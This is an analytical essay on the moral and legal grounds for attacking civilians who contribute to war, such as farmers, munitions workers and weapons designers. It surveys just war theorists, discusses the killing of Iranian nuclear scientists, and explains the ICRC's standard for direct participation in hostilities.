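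Suppose a machinist makes shell casings that her employer has convinced her are parts for fire extinguishers, and she could not have known otherwise. Under Nagel's test her ignorance makes no difference, since she is helping to arm soldiers. McMahan would say that she is not liable because she is not responsible for the threat. He and the philosopher Michael Otsuka argued independently in 1994 that killing a person who threatens others through no fault of her own is normally as hard to justify as killing an innocent bystander. An enemy might still be justified in bombing the factory, but would have to count her death as harm to an innocent person.

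The hardest problem for McMahan is how much responsibility makes a person liable to attack. One of his own examples suggests that very little is enough. A careful motorist with a well-maintained car loses control in a freak accident, and the car heads for a pedestrian. McMahan thinks she is liable to defensive force because she chose to drive, knowing that it carried a small risk to others. But the farmer can foresee where her wheat will go better than the motorist could foresee the accident, so if the motorist is liable, the farmer may be too, along with millions of taxpayers and voters. A higher threshold would exclude many frightened and misinformed conscripts, and a country could then hardly resist an invasion without killing large numbers of people who had kept their right not to be attacked. Philosophers call this the responsibility dilemma.

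McMahan replies partly by defending the legal ban on attacking civilians. Every army believes its cause is just, and no pilot can judge how responsible a civilian is, so a law that allowed attacks on responsible civilians would in practice expose all civilians to attack. The ban is sensible policy for governments, but it doesn't solve the moral problem, because the farmer's rights still depend on how small her share of the responsibility is.

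### How much help is too much

Cécile Fabre (2009), in *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War*, notes that civilians often take part in wars as citizens and workers. She doubts that the difference between guns and food matters as much as Walzer claims, because soldiers need both to fight. In her view, the significance of a person's contribution to wrongful killing matters more than the kind of goods they supply. Any one worker's contribution is usually marginal, so most workers in both munitions and food production are not liable to lethal attack.

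Under this reasoning, the shell worker has more protection from attack than Walzer allows, and the designer has less. The factory can replace a shell worker within a week, but if the guided shell depends on something only the designer knows how to do, her contribution may be as large as a whole shift's. The reasoning would also apply to a farmer who was a regiment's only source of food, although such farmers must be rare.

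If a marginal contribution protects the shell worker from attack, it should also protect the many soldiers who contribute very little. Walzer cites S. L. A. Marshall's finding that most American front-line troops in the Second World War never fired their weapons. Historians have since disputed Marshall's figures, but every army has cooks, clerks and men who deliberately shoot to miss. One could reply that soldiers act together and share liability for what their whole unit does, but the same reasoning would apply to factory workers, who also act together.

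Helen Frowe accepts more of this than most philosophers. In *Defensive Killing* (2014) she argues that the moral rules for killing in war are the same as those for killing between individuals, and that civilians who intentionally contribute to an unjust war, whether politically, materially, strategically or financially, forfeit their rights against soldiers on the just side. Their liability depends on whether they intentionally passed up a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing. On this view, the designer and the shell worker would both be liable if they could have taken other work. The farmer might be too, if she sells to the army to help it win.

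Oxford Political Review's *The ‘Unjust War’ Trap* (2023) objects to Frowe's example of a murderer chasing his victim through a plane. The victim has a parachute and could jump, but Frowe thinks she is justified in killing him anyway. The reviewer replies that very few civilians play a part in a war as crucial as the murderer's, and that Frowe overlooks differences in how much people contribute. This objection is good in the farmer's case but weaker in the designer's. The parachute also matters because it lets the victim escape without killing. If liability does not depend on whether killing is necessary, a government could call a designer liable without showing that sabotage or arrest would have failed, though it would still need another argument that killing her was permissible.

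Lars Christie argues in *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm* that a person can be liable to defensive harm without being causally responsible for a threat. Suppose the army cancels the guided shell and buys a rival company's instead. On Fabre's view, the designer is not liable to be killed, because she has contributed to no killing. If Christie is right, she might still be liable. But if she has no causal link to the harm, it is hard to explain how killing her would defend anyone, and the argument for killing her starts to resemble an argument for punishment.

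### A convention worth keeping

George Mavrodes thought it was a mistake to base civilian immunity on innocence, since a conscript may hate the war and a civilian may have campaigned for it. In *Conventions and the Morality of War* (1975), he imagined a statesman worrying about how many people die in wars. Far fewer would die if each country sent one champion and accepted the result of the duel. States will not agree to that, but they might agree to limit the fighting to their armies. If both sides keep to the rule, fewer people die. Mavrodes argued that people have a duty to follow a useful convention once it is in force, much as they have a duty to drive on the same side of the road as everyone else. On his view, civilians are immune because a convention protects them. No country has a duty to follow the duelling convention, since a country that sent one champion against an army would lose.

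Facts about the farmer, the worker and the designer as individuals hardly matter on this account. None of them may be attacked if the convention covers civilians in general, but it could equally exclude munitions workers, and then the shell worker would have no complaint. A pilot can follow a clear rule like this without knowing anything about the people below or who started the war, which is an advantage over McMahan's and Frowe's accounts.

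Even if an enemy starts killing a state's designers, the state may not kill the enemy's designers in return. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron points out that killing people is normally murder, and that the laws of war make an exception for killing soldiers. If the convention broke down, the ordinary prohibition on murder would remain, and it protects designers along with everybody else. His argument also applies in peacetime, when there is no such exception.

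Yitzhak Benbaji and Daniel Statman give the rules a firmer basis in *War by Agreement* (2019). They regard the laws and customs of war as a morally binding contract that replaces the individual principles McMahan and others defend. On their view, the designer may be responsible, but the contract still grants her immunity. Burri (2022) objects in *If You Care About a Rule, Why Weaken Its Enforcement Dimension?* that states that care about the ban on aggression have reason to want soldiers to refuse to fight in aggressive wars, yet the contract lets soldiers fight in them without breaking any rule.

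If civilian immunity rests on shared practice, Duroy and Trenta's warning about assassination becomes more serious. Each time other states tolerate the killing of a civilian expert, the practice weakens a little, and so does the protection it gives other experts, including those in the country that did the killing.

### Worse, even if they share the blame

Seth Lazar (2015), in *Sparing Civilians*, tries to defend civilians without claiming that they are all blameless. He had earlier raised the responsibility dilemma as an objection to McMahan, and he does not think immunity can rest on liability alone. He defends Moral Distinction, the thesis that killing civilians in war is, with rare exceptions, worse than killing soldiers. He argues that several factors make a killing worse, and that more of these factors are usually present when civilians are killed.

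One of Lazar's arguments against killing civilians is that it is usually unnecessary, because it often fails or backfires. But he thinks attacking civilians has sometimes worked, according to the review of *Sparing Civilians* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. In the Second Boer War, the British wore down the Boer guerrillas by victimising their families, whom the men could not defend while they were away fighting. An argument based only on usefulness would not have protected those families.

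Lazar distinguishes opportunistic from eliminative killing. An opportunistic killer uses the victim to get something, as when an army bombs a town to frighten its government into surrender. An eliminative killer removes a problem the victim poses, as when a soldier shoots the sniper firing at him. Opportunistic killing is harder to justify, and Lazar thinks that attacks on civilians are usually more opportunistic than attacks on soldiers. Critics doubt that this difference is so consistent, since armies also kill soldiers to frighten governments.

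The distinction gives the designer little protection. A state that kills her so that the shell never gets finished is removing a problem she poses, which is a fairly pure case of eliminative killing. If it kills her to scare her colleagues into resigning, it is using her. A state that kills an expert may well hope for both results, and the second aim counts against the killing even if the first does not.

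Lazar's argument about risk gives the designer more protection. He thinks that a killing is worse the more likely it is, on the killer's evidence, that the victim is not liable. An invading soldier's uniform and rifle are evidence that he is liable. With a civilian, the attacker has to find out what she does, what she knows and whether she could have refused. Spies may learn what the designer does, but they will often have to guess at the rest. Lazar also gives weight to the vulnerability and defencelessness of civilians. The designer is as defenceless as the farmer, with no weapon, no bunker and no comrades to return fire.

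In *Vulnerable and Defenceless*, Victor Tadros objects that some of these arguments do not obviously apply to people with evil aims. If opportunistic killing is harder to justify, it needs a better reason to be permissible. But an invader has no good reason to kill anyone, so his killing of civilians may be no worse than his killing of soldiers. Tadros proposes a narrower principle for those whose aims are just. A state that kills to prevent a catastrophe will say that its aims are just, so the narrower principle would still apply to it. In *Strengthening moral distinction*, Lazar (2018) answers his critics chapter by chapter and still defends the original thesis.

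Even if Lazar is right that killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers, it does not follow that killing civilians is always wrong. A large enough danger might outweigh the difference, as Walzer also allows in what he calls a supreme emergency.

### What each account turns on

Nearly every account rules out attacking the farmer, and the shell worker's case depends mostly on whether the target is her factory or the worker herself. Philosophers disagree most about the designer. Her knowledge, her freedom to refuse the work and the difficulty of replacing her all count against her, but her work is not yet hurting anyone.

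| Account | What matters about a person | Farmer | Shell-factory worker | Weapons designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anscombe, Nagel, Walzer | Present activity | Immune | Attackable, for Walzer only at work | Like the shell worker, if developing a future weapon counts as present harm |
| McMahan | Responsibility for an unjust threat | Probably not liable | Possibly liable | Probably liable |
| Fabre | Size of contribution | Not liable | Usually not liable | Liable if her part is large |
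| Frowe | Intentional contribution to an unjust war | Liable if she means to help the war | Liable if she could have refused | Liable if she could have refused |
| Mavrodes | Membership of a protected class | Immune | Depends on the convention | Depends on the convention |
| Lazar | Membership of a class, and how and why the attacker kills | Much worse to kill than a soldier | Worse to kill than a soldier | Worse to kill than a soldier, perhaps by less |

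## The killing of nuclear scientists in Iran and the moral arguments over it

States have attacked people like the weapons designer since the Second World War, most often in nuclear programmes. In Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops* (2025), the political scientists Rachel Whitlark and Jenna Jordan report nearly 100 cases between 1944 and 2025, counting capture, threats and injury as well as killing. The people attacked worked on nine national programmes. The United States and Israel allegedly carried out the most attacks, and Britain and the Soviet Union carried out others.

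### From 1944 to the war of 2026

During the Second World War, the Western Allies and the Soviet Union raced to capture German scientists. In December 1944 an American intelligence agent, Moe Berg, attended a lecture by the physicist Werner Heisenberg in Zurich, with orders to kill him if Germany seemed close to an atomic bomb. Berg heard nothing to suggest that it was and left him alone. A more nervous agent might have killed Heisenberg, even though Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

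In 1962 and 1963 Israeli agents threatened and attacked German engineers who were building rockets for Egypt. Many of the engineers went home over the next few years, after West Germany offered them jobs. Whitlark and Jordan also list an alleged Israeli attack in 1980 on an Italian engineer's home and firm, which was meant to warn Europeans who were helping Iraq's nuclear programme.

Four men connected with Iran's nuclear programme died in attacks between January 2010 and January 2012. Two of them, Masoud Alimohammadi and Majid Shahriari, had been leading figures in the Amad Plan, the country's secret nuclear weapons programme of the early 2000s. The last of the four to die was deputy head of the enrichment plant at Natanz. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had run the Amad Plan, died in another attack in November 2020.

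Counts of the earlier deaths vary. *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* (2025), from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, puts the number killed before June 2025 at six, while Whitlark and Jordan count ten since 2007. The difference probably comes from unexplained deaths and people whose part in the programme is uncertain. Some lists, for instance, begin with a man who died in 2007 of disputed causes.

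On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and military commanders. The Israeli military, the IDF (2025), announced that it had killed nine senior nuclear scientists that day, and its list later grew to eleven. Whitlark and Jordan, writing within a week of the first strikes, reported at least 14 killed. The Institute for Science and International Security later reached 19 by adding eight people named in Iranian media. It found no evidence that any of the eight had worked for the Amad Plan or for SPND, the defence research organisation that succeeded it, though little public information about them exists. One of the eight was the wife of a scientist on Israel's list, and another was an AI expert who may have died only because a neighbouring building exploded, so Israel probably meant to kill fewer than 19.

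The killings resumed in 2026. The IDF (2026) announced that its opening strike on 28 February had killed SPND's chairman and a former chairman. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, reported the deaths of more nuclear scientists in March. On 28 March airstrikes killed SPND's head of research and members of his family, according to Iran International's *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026). A total for 2026 is hard to establish, partly because some reports mix deaths from the two wars. For example, Defense Mirror's *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days* (2026) includes two men who died in June 2025 in its list of the recent dead.

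### What Israel and Iran say

Israel did not claim responsibility for the earlier killings when they happened, but it immediately claimed responsibility for those in June 2025. The IDF called the dead scientists "significant knowledge centers" with decades of experience developing nuclear weapons, and said their deaths were a significant blow to Iran's ability to acquire weapons of mass destruction. Netanyahu said the wider operation was meant to remove a threat to Israel's survival.

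Michael Schmitt summarises Israel's reasons to worry in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). Iran held about 400 kilograms of uranium, enough for ten warheads, and had enriched it to 60%, not far below the 90% needed for a weapon. The day before the attack, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Media reports after the attack described secret teams of scientists whose work would have let Iran produce a weapon in weeks. But in May, according to PBS's *Strike on Iran*, the IAEA had found no evidence of a systematic weapons programme.

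Iran's Foreign Ministry replied that the scientists were civilians. It called the killings war crimes, crimes against humanity and state terrorism, and pointed out that many of the victims died in residential areas with their families. It also said the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that the programme was peaceful. That overstates the agency's position, since the IAEA had said it could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons. But the ministry's complaint about attacks on people at home does not depend on whether the programme was peaceful.

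### The argument for permission

In *Assassination* (2014), an article about the earlier killings in Iran, the political theorist Tamar Meisels argues that scientists who make weapons may "in some cases" be morally liable to direct attack. Her reasons are that some theorists hold civilians liable for unjust threats and that munitions workers already have less protection than other civilians. She accepts that scientists are legally civilians and that there are powerful moral arguments against assassination.

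To apply that conclusion to a particular scientist, a defender of the killings has to show that the scientist knowingly works on a weapon, that the weapon threatens mass killing, that the scientist is hard to replace, and that killing him spares many other people.

There is good evidence that the older men knew what they were working on. Nine of the eleven on Israel's list had worked on the Amad Plan, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, and all eleven had some connection with SPND. Israel took records of the Amad Plan from a Tehran archive in 2018. They show that Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, who later led Iran's Atomic Energy Organization and died in the 2025 attack, proposed how to choose an underground test site. They also record meetings in 2003 at which he and his colleagues discussed which activities they could explain as ordinary research and which they had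 to hide. One of them said that neutron research could not be excused as defensive. On McMahan's account, such knowledge does much to make them responsible for the threat, if the threat is unjust.

Few people would deny that a nuclear weapon in hostile hands can threaten mass killing. A handful of bombs could destroy a country as small as Israel. Abbasi-Davani had recently said on Iranian television that Iran could make nuclear weapons and could get one into Israel or the United States without a missile or a plane. A defender of the killings can add that other states have to act before the weapon exists, because attacking a nuclear-armed state is so dangerous.

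Some of the dead were also rare specialists. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that has long campaigned for pressure on Iran, described one of them as among the country's few senior experts in nuclear physics and bomb yields. The Institute for Science and International Security argues that in such a secretive programme only a few people probably knew how the parts of a weapon were meant to work together. If so, Fabre's reason for sparing most munitions workers, that each contributes only marginally, would apply to the technicians but not to these few people.

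The last premise is that killing one person spares many, who could be the victims of a future bomb or of whatever an attacker would do instead. Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer whom Schmitt quotes, had the second group in mind. He thought civilians working on crucial weapons were "far more combatants than civilians", and that their civilian status should not put ordinary civilians at risk. A pilot forbidden to aim at ten indispensable scientists might instead bomb the factories and railways around them, which could kill far more people.

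The Second World War only partly supports Parks's argument. In August 1943 the British bombed the German rocket centre at Peenemünde, aiming partly at the housing where the scientists and engineers lived. The raid killed two important engineers and several hundred other people, most of them foreign labourers in a nearby camp. Attacking a few scientists is better for other civilians only if the attack hits just the scientists and replaces a more destructive one.

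Israel's killing of Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025 accompanied a war rather than replacing one. Whitlark and Jordan note that Israel was unusual in combining the killing of scientists with a bombing campaign against the programme's buildings. The more selective killings of 2010 to 2012 fit Parks's argument better, but they raise the question of whether Israel would have been entitled to start a war then.

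### Whether the threat was real enough

In *Science Under the Gun*, Garren (2016) argues that avoiding a war would not justify the killings. He thinks a state may choose a smaller use of force over a war only if it would be justified in fighting the war. Similarly, if killing a person would be wrong, capturing him instead needs its own justification. When the earlier victims died, Iran was by all accounts several years from being able to produce a bomb. It had not attacked the United States or Israel and was not about to, so Garren thinks neither country had a right to use any greater force that the killings could replace.

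Garren goes too far in applying this point to sanctions, since a state may refuse to trade with a neighbour it has no right to invade. But he is right about killing, because a person's right to life does not weaken when somebody else is considering a war.

Garren does not think scientists are always immune, either. He believes Robert Oppenheimer and some other civilians on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bombs, could reasonably count as participants in the war. An Iranian scientist could lose his immunity in the same way if there were a just war against Iran, he were building a bomb to use against the other side, and that use were likely. Even then, he would lose it only while he was working on the bomb. Garren says nobody knew whether the men killed by 2012 were building a bomb. He adds that designing centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, does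 not prove an intention to build a bomb, nor does a president's angry speech prove that it would be used.

The case in 2025 was stronger. Iran had far more enriched uranium, and the eleven men on Israel's list had much clearer links to weapons work. But most of the detailed evidence about them comes from before 2004, when the Amad Plan officially ended. The Institute for Science and International Security argues that the plan's leaders preserved the necessary skills afterwards, partly in universities, so that secret projects could recruit people who had them. Maintaining that pool of expertise is different from building a bomb. Abbasi-Davani said on television that he would work on nuclear weapons if asked, which suggests that he was willing but nobody had yet asked him.

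Israel could reply that by the time Iran's leaders gave the order, it would be too late to stop them. That is a serious answer if the reports that Iran could build a weapon within weeks were right. But it relies on what the scientist is able to do rather than what he is doing, and a physicist who refuses to work on weapons may have the same ability.

Another difficulty is who decides that a threat is unjust. Garren observes that Iran would have described the United States and Israel as brutal and aggressive, just as they described Iran. Iran's Foreign Ministry emphasizes Israel's own nuclear arsenal, which it estimates at 75 to 400 warheads and which the IAEA cannot inspect. An Iranian planner could apply the four premises to an Israeli weapons scientist, who also knows what he is making and may be hard to replace. A defender of Israel would answer that its weapons exist to deter attack,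 while Iran's leaders talk about destroying Israel. If that is true, the two cases are different, but Iran's leaders could still believe the reverse and act on it.

### People killed at home

Most of the scientists killed in June 2025 were not at work, and a man asleep in his flat is not threatening anyone. Nagel's test of current harmlessness seems to protect him, as does Walzer's view that munitions workers should not be attacked at home. Defenders of the killings can answer that building a bomb takes years and that the danger does not go away every evening, but this is also true of shell production. The scientist differs in that his knowledge survives the destruction of his laboratory. That makes killing him more useful, but it is hard to see why it should make him more of a threat while he sleeps.

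The deaths of relatives and neighbours are a more serious moral problem, because no account of immunity makes these people liable to attack. According to Iran's Foreign Ministry, one university lecturer killed on 14 June died with his wife, three children and parents-in-law. An attack on 20 June killed a specialist in strategic defence and his wife and critically injured their only child. A third scientist, Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, survived an attack on 13 June that killed his 17-year-old son, according to an Associated Press report in Dawn, and died in another strike on 24 June. The head of research killed in March 2026 had already lost his wife in the June war.

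A defender of the killings would call these deaths incidental and weigh them against the lives at stake. The result depends heavily on whether the scientist is replaceable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finished bomb would have a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people, and that a programme has a 20% chance of finishing one. If killing a scientist reduces the chance of finishing to 19%, it saves ten lives on average. If her colleagues can take over most of her work, so that the chance falls only to 19.9%, it saves one. A strike that also killed her husband and two children would then kill more innocent people than it saved, even leaving aside her own rights and the risk of retaliation.

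Some of these deaths may also have been useful to the attacker. During the war, Israel used social media to warn a much larger group of scientists that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks this made clear to any engineer considering such work that he would be risking his own life and potentially his family's. Even if Israel did not intend relatives to die, dead children are harder to describe as only a side effect if the campaign works partly because scientists fear for their children. Lazar's objection to opportunistic killing would then apply.

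### Knowledge as a capital offence

Garren asks why, if a state may kill a few scientists to delay a bomb, it may not also kill their spouses and children, the builders of the laboratories, the drivers who deliver the materials, or students who plan to become nuclear scientists.

Meisels can exclude the spouses and children, because they have no responsibility for the weapon. Fabre's reasoning would also exclude the builders and drivers, who contribute little and are easy to replace. The doctoral student is harder to exclude, because an attacker worried about expertise rather than present work may have reason to kill him before he becomes an expert. A defender who wants to protect students has to insist on evidence of weapons work, and that condition would also protect some of their professors.

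Michael Gross argued in *Assassination and Targeted Killing* (2006) that a state that kills a civilian by name for what he has done is imposing something like a death sentence, and that doing so without due process is murder. He and some others suggested judicial review or trials in absentia, though he acknowledges Meisels's point that judges would find it hard to do either consistently. Trying an engineer would be particularly awkward, since he may have broken no law of his own country and a foreign court would have to rely on intelligence it could not publish.

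Supporters of the killings can reply that self-defence is not punishment and that soldiers don't get trials either. But self-defence is limited by what a person is doing now, and some statements about Iran's scientists ignore that limit. Ynetnews' *Dead men walking* quotes Danny Citrinowicz, a former head of the Iran desk in Israeli military intelligence, as saying after the June war that any scientist who "deals with the nuclear issue" would face death or the threat of it. Taken literally, that includes people who run power stations or make medical isotopes. This was a former official's prediction and not Israeli policy, but the difference might not matter much to a scientist deciding whether to keep his job.

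Hecker and Milani, in *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists*, add that these scientists have faced intimidation and prison from their own government. This matters for liability, because Frowe and McMahan both ask whether a person could have refused. An engineer who faces prison for leaving a programme and death for staying has less choice than the argument for permitting such killings assumes. Hecker and Milani call such threats against scientists morally indefensible, whoever makes them. That is too sweeping if it covers a scientist who is assembling a bomb for an aggressive war, because being a scientist gives him no more protection than being a gunner would.

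### Whether killing scientists delays a weapon

Even killing a liable person must be necessary, and it isn't necessary if it achieves nothing or if a less harmful act would work equally well.

Whitlark and Jordan's collection of cases is the broadest evidence on the first point. An earlier version, which Whitlark presented at the University of Notre Dame, counted 48 killings. According to NDISC, the university's international security centre, she said there that 48 is not many if the method works and a lot if it doesn't.

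They conclude that killing scientists can delay a nuclear programme but is unlikely to end it by itself, and may make a government want nuclear weapons more. Iran may have thousands of other people with relevant training. Dead scientists can also become martyrs, and public anger can strengthen support for the programme.

These findings deserve some weight but are not conclusive. States usually attack scientists in programmes that already worry them, and often use sanctions, sabotage and diplomacy at the same time, so the effect of the killings is hard to isolate. Nobody can observe how fast the same programme would have moved if the scientists had lived. Whitlark and Jordan's article also gives no estimate of the average delay, and a government that expected a bomb within months might consider even a short delay worthwhile.

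In 2012, William Tobey, a former American nonproliferation official, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that he doubted killing scientists would stop Iran's programme and warned that it could hinder diplomacy and inspections. Events after Fakhrizadeh's death fit that warning. Within days, Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered enrichment to 20% and threatened to restrict inspectors. Some legislators had already wanted such a law, but the killing made it easier to pass. By the following spring, Iran was enriching to 60%.

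The Institute for Science and International Security agrees that Iran could manage the earlier losses in the long run, but thinks 2025 was different. Israel killed many experts at once, threatened those who might replace them, wrecked weapons laboratories and destroyed a copy of the programme's archive. The institute argues that knowledge can be lost or forgotten. The archive matters because the Amad leaders had worried about such a loss. At the meetings in 2003, two of them urged their colleagues to document everything they had done.

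Iranian officials disagreed about the damage. One said that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead. The president of a Tehran university that lost five scientists admitted that the deaths had left a gap that would take time to fill. The eleven men on Israel's list were 60 years old on average, and several had taught for decades. They were more experienced than their successors but had also had a long time to train them.

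Estimates of the delay after June 2025 differ partly because they refer to different activities. An Israeli envoy told the Associated Press that the loss of the whole group had set the programme back by "quite a number of years". Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months and that "the knowledge is there", as Michigan Public (2025) reported. The envoy was talking about building a weapon and Grossi about enrichment, and the killings probably affected the two differently. Six of the eleven scientists on Israel's list were experts in explosives or in setting them off, and only two had done theoretical work on centrifuges, so both men could be right. However, Israel had a reason to exaggerate its success, and other analysts told the Associated Press that Iran had people who could take over.

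The 2026 war has not produced a clear answer. Two months into it, the Institute for Science and International Security judged that the strikes had badly set back Iran's ability to build a weapon (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*). The IAEA's first report after the war began made no major change to its assessment of the programme (The Algemeiner, 2026, *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*). That is weak evidence that the strikes failed, because the agency could not establish what had survived without sending inspectors back. Grossi told The Jerusalem Post that rebuilding was very possible, since "you cannot unlearn what you've learned". Israel also went on killing SPND's leaders in 2026, so it evidently did not think the first round had been enough.

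Even if the institute is right about the setback, it is hard to say how much of it came from the deaths, because Israel destroyed laboratories, equipment and records in the same campaigns. If that destruction alone would have delayed a weapon almost as long, most of the killings were unnecessary. If a few experts could have rebuilt everything from memory, the killings added more to the delay. The public evidence does not show which is true, and that is a reason against killing people whose own weapons work is uncertain.

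The survivors may also become harder to monitor. Ynetnews reported that Iran had moved them into hiding, and that Israel believed some were now working at SPND on explosives, neutron physics and warhead design. If so, the threats failed to deter them. Others might leave the country and take their skills to another government. Western states had the same fear about Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s and paid many of them to do civilian research. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, worked with Russian nuclear scientists in those years. He and Milani argue that dealing with nuclear dangers requires international cooperation with the experts whom the killings target. A scientist who fears that a foreign government will kill him has good reason to avoid its researchers and any inspector who might learn his name.

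## When a weapons scientist takes a direct part in hostilities

Lawyers ask whether the scientist was taking a direct part in hostilities when he was attacked. Neither his guilt nor the size of the danger settles that question, which is narrower than the one philosophers ask about these killings. Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Neither Israel nor Iran has joined the treaty. Most lawyers think the rule binds every state anyway, as customary law, though the United States holds that the treaty's wording does not fully match custom.

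The treaty does not define direct participation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held expert meetings over five years to clarify the term, but the experts, who included Michael Schmitt, could not agree on several sensitive points. The ICRC (2008) therefore issued its own interpretation, the 2009 *Interpretive Guidance*. It is not binding on states, but lawyers who dislike parts of it still use its terms in their arguments.

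Under the Guidance, a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities by carrying out a specific hostile act. Having a particular job or employer is not enough. The act must meet three conditions:

1. Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
2. Direct causation: the act, or a coordinated military operation of which it is an integral part, causes that harm directly.
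3. Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to cause the harm in support of one side in the conflict and to the detriment of the other.

Suppose two states are at war and one is developing its first nuclear weapon. A civilian physicist at a government institute is designing part of the weapon.

### Harm and purpose

The physicist probably meets the first condition. The harm only has to be reasonably expected, and it need not involve violence. Wiretapping the enemy's high command would be enough. In his Lieber Institute essay on the Iranian scientists, Schmitt argues that merely possessing a nuclear weapon nearly always meets this condition, because the enemy then has to avoid operations that might provoke its use. He thinks a scientist who is in fact helping to develop such a weapon clearly meets it too. That conclusion is fair for an active weapons programme, but it is premature if the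 government has not decided to build a bomb, because the harm then depends on a political decision that may never come.

Belligerent nexus depends on the purpose of the work. Schmitt says the scientist must be doing the research in order to produce or use a weapon, so research that merely turns out to be useful to a weapons programme does not qualify. A physicist whose government forces her to work on the bomb still qualifies, because the ICRC looks at the objective purpose of the act and not at the person's state of mind. The ICRC makes an exception for people who are totally unaware of their role, such as a driver who does not know there is a bomb in his truck.

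The law is harsher here than McMahan's theory, which takes coercion into account. The ICRC explains that civilians lose protection because of military necessity, not as punishment for wrongdoing.

### One causal step

Most of the legal dispute about scientists concerns causation. Under the ICRC's Guidance, an act is direct participation only if it brings about the harm "in one causal step". Work that builds up a state's capacity to do harm is indirect participation, and civilians who do it keep their protection. The Guidance gives scientific research and design as examples, along with the production and transport of weapons, unless they are an integral part of a specific military operation.

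The physicist's design is several steps away from any harm. Other people have to make the parts, assemble the weapon and fit it to a missile. Then a leader has to order its use and a crew has to launch it.

A person can take a direct part without firing the weapon. In a drone strike, the people who fly the aircraft, mark the target or pass on orders all participate directly. The harm can also come later. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for an attack counts even if the attack is the next day and the crew will choose the target in flight, but moving them from a factory to a storehouse for unspecified later use does not. By this reasoning, the physicist would take a direct part if she went to a launch site to prepare a warhead for a planned strike, but not while she is still designing it.

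Under the ICRC's standard, a scientist's importance to a weapons programme does not affect whether she takes a direct part in hostilities. One of several lookouts at an ambush takes a direct part even if the ambush would succeed without him, while a munitions worker does not, even though the fighting depends on ammunition. The ICRC rejected looser standards, such as "materially facilitating harm", because they would cover the entire war effort and expose much of the population to attack.

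The ICRC counts planting or detonating an improvised bomb as direct participation in hostilities, but not assembling one in a workshop. Experts with military experience thought assembly should count too. According to Schmitt, these bombs were then causing more coalition casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan than any other weapon, and insurgents often made them near where they would soon use them. At the fourth expert meeting, one participant contrasted an industrial worker with someone in a basement building a bomb that explodes the next day on the road to Baghdad airport (ICRC 2006). Another replied that the law could not protect a state's armaments workers better than it protected insurgents' bomb makers, and the experts never resolved the disagreement.

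The military experts seem right that people assembling a bomb in a basement are taking a direct part in hostilities, because the bomb is nearly ready and somebody will probably use it within days. That reason does not apply to the physicist, whose weapon may be years from completion. The case for treating her as a direct participant has to rest on the weapon's importance, and the bomb assemblers' case does not show that importance can replace closeness to an attack.

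### The exceptional expert

A footnote in the Guidance (number 122 in the ICRC's printed text, though Schmitt cites it as 121) has become central to the debate about Iran. It reports that participants in the meetings generally regarded civilian scientists and weapons experts as protected. But some doubted that this held in "extreme situations" where one civilian's expertise was exceptional and could decide the outcome of a conflict. The footnote gives the example of nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War.

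According to the 2006 record, one expert recalled that opinions had been mixed the year before on whether an enemy could target specialists in decisive new weapons. Several others insisted that there had been a consensus since the Second World War that nuclear weapons experts were not direct participants, however valuable they were. One of them pointed out that if such work counted as direct participation, states would have to bring these people into the armed forces or leave them as unprivileged combatants, whom an enemy may prosecute simply for taking part. Another expert agreed with the general rule but doubted whether it could hold in an extreme case.

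In Articles of War, Zwanenburg concludes from this exchange that most of the legal experts thought nuclear scientists kept their protection. Dumont and Budelmann go further in Völkerrechtsblog and find an "overwhelming consensus". Schmitt, however, recalls a fair amount of support, including his own, for the idea that not all weapons are equal. Since the record contains no vote, Zwanenburg's description is safer than Dumont and Budelmann's.

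The footnote records a doubt but does not create an exception, and the sentence it is attached to classes research and design as indirect participation. An exception for unusually valuable people would also conflict with the ICRC's view that even an indispensable contribution may be indirect.

Zwanenburg adds that a scientist today arguably contributes less as an individual than Oppenheimer did. That is plausible where the basic physics is widely known, but less so if only a few people know how a particular weapon fits together. A weapon that does not yet exist is also unlikely to decide a twelve-day war, so the footnote helps Israel only if the relevant conflict is much longer.

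### Civilians in name only

Hays Parks would have treated leading weapons scientists almost as soldiers. He distinguished the general war effort, which may involve most of a population, from the "military effort", which included wartime research on radar and rockets. Schmitt quotes him saying that some people's work is so critical to military success that they are "civilians in name and garb only". Parks thought that the treaty protected such people if the warring states had joined it, but that customary law did not.

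In a 1989 legal memorandum for the US Army, Parks offered a rule of thumb: if a government exempts someone from military service because he is worth more to the war effort in his civilian job, an enemy may well be entitled to attack him. His main example was a civilian scientist in a key position in a vital weapons programme. But Britain exempted many coal miners, railwaymen and farm workers from service in the Second World War for much the same reason. The rule would therefore make targets of people whom Parks presumably wanted to protect, and it would give no guidance about a state without conscription.

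The official American view has remained more permissive than the Red Cross's. In *Totality of the Circumstances*, Krebsbach (2017) contrasts the Guidance with the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* and notes that the United States had been at war continuously for over fifteen years. States make the law of war, so the views of one that fights so often carry some weight, but Dumont and Budelmann describe the American position on scientists as a minority one.

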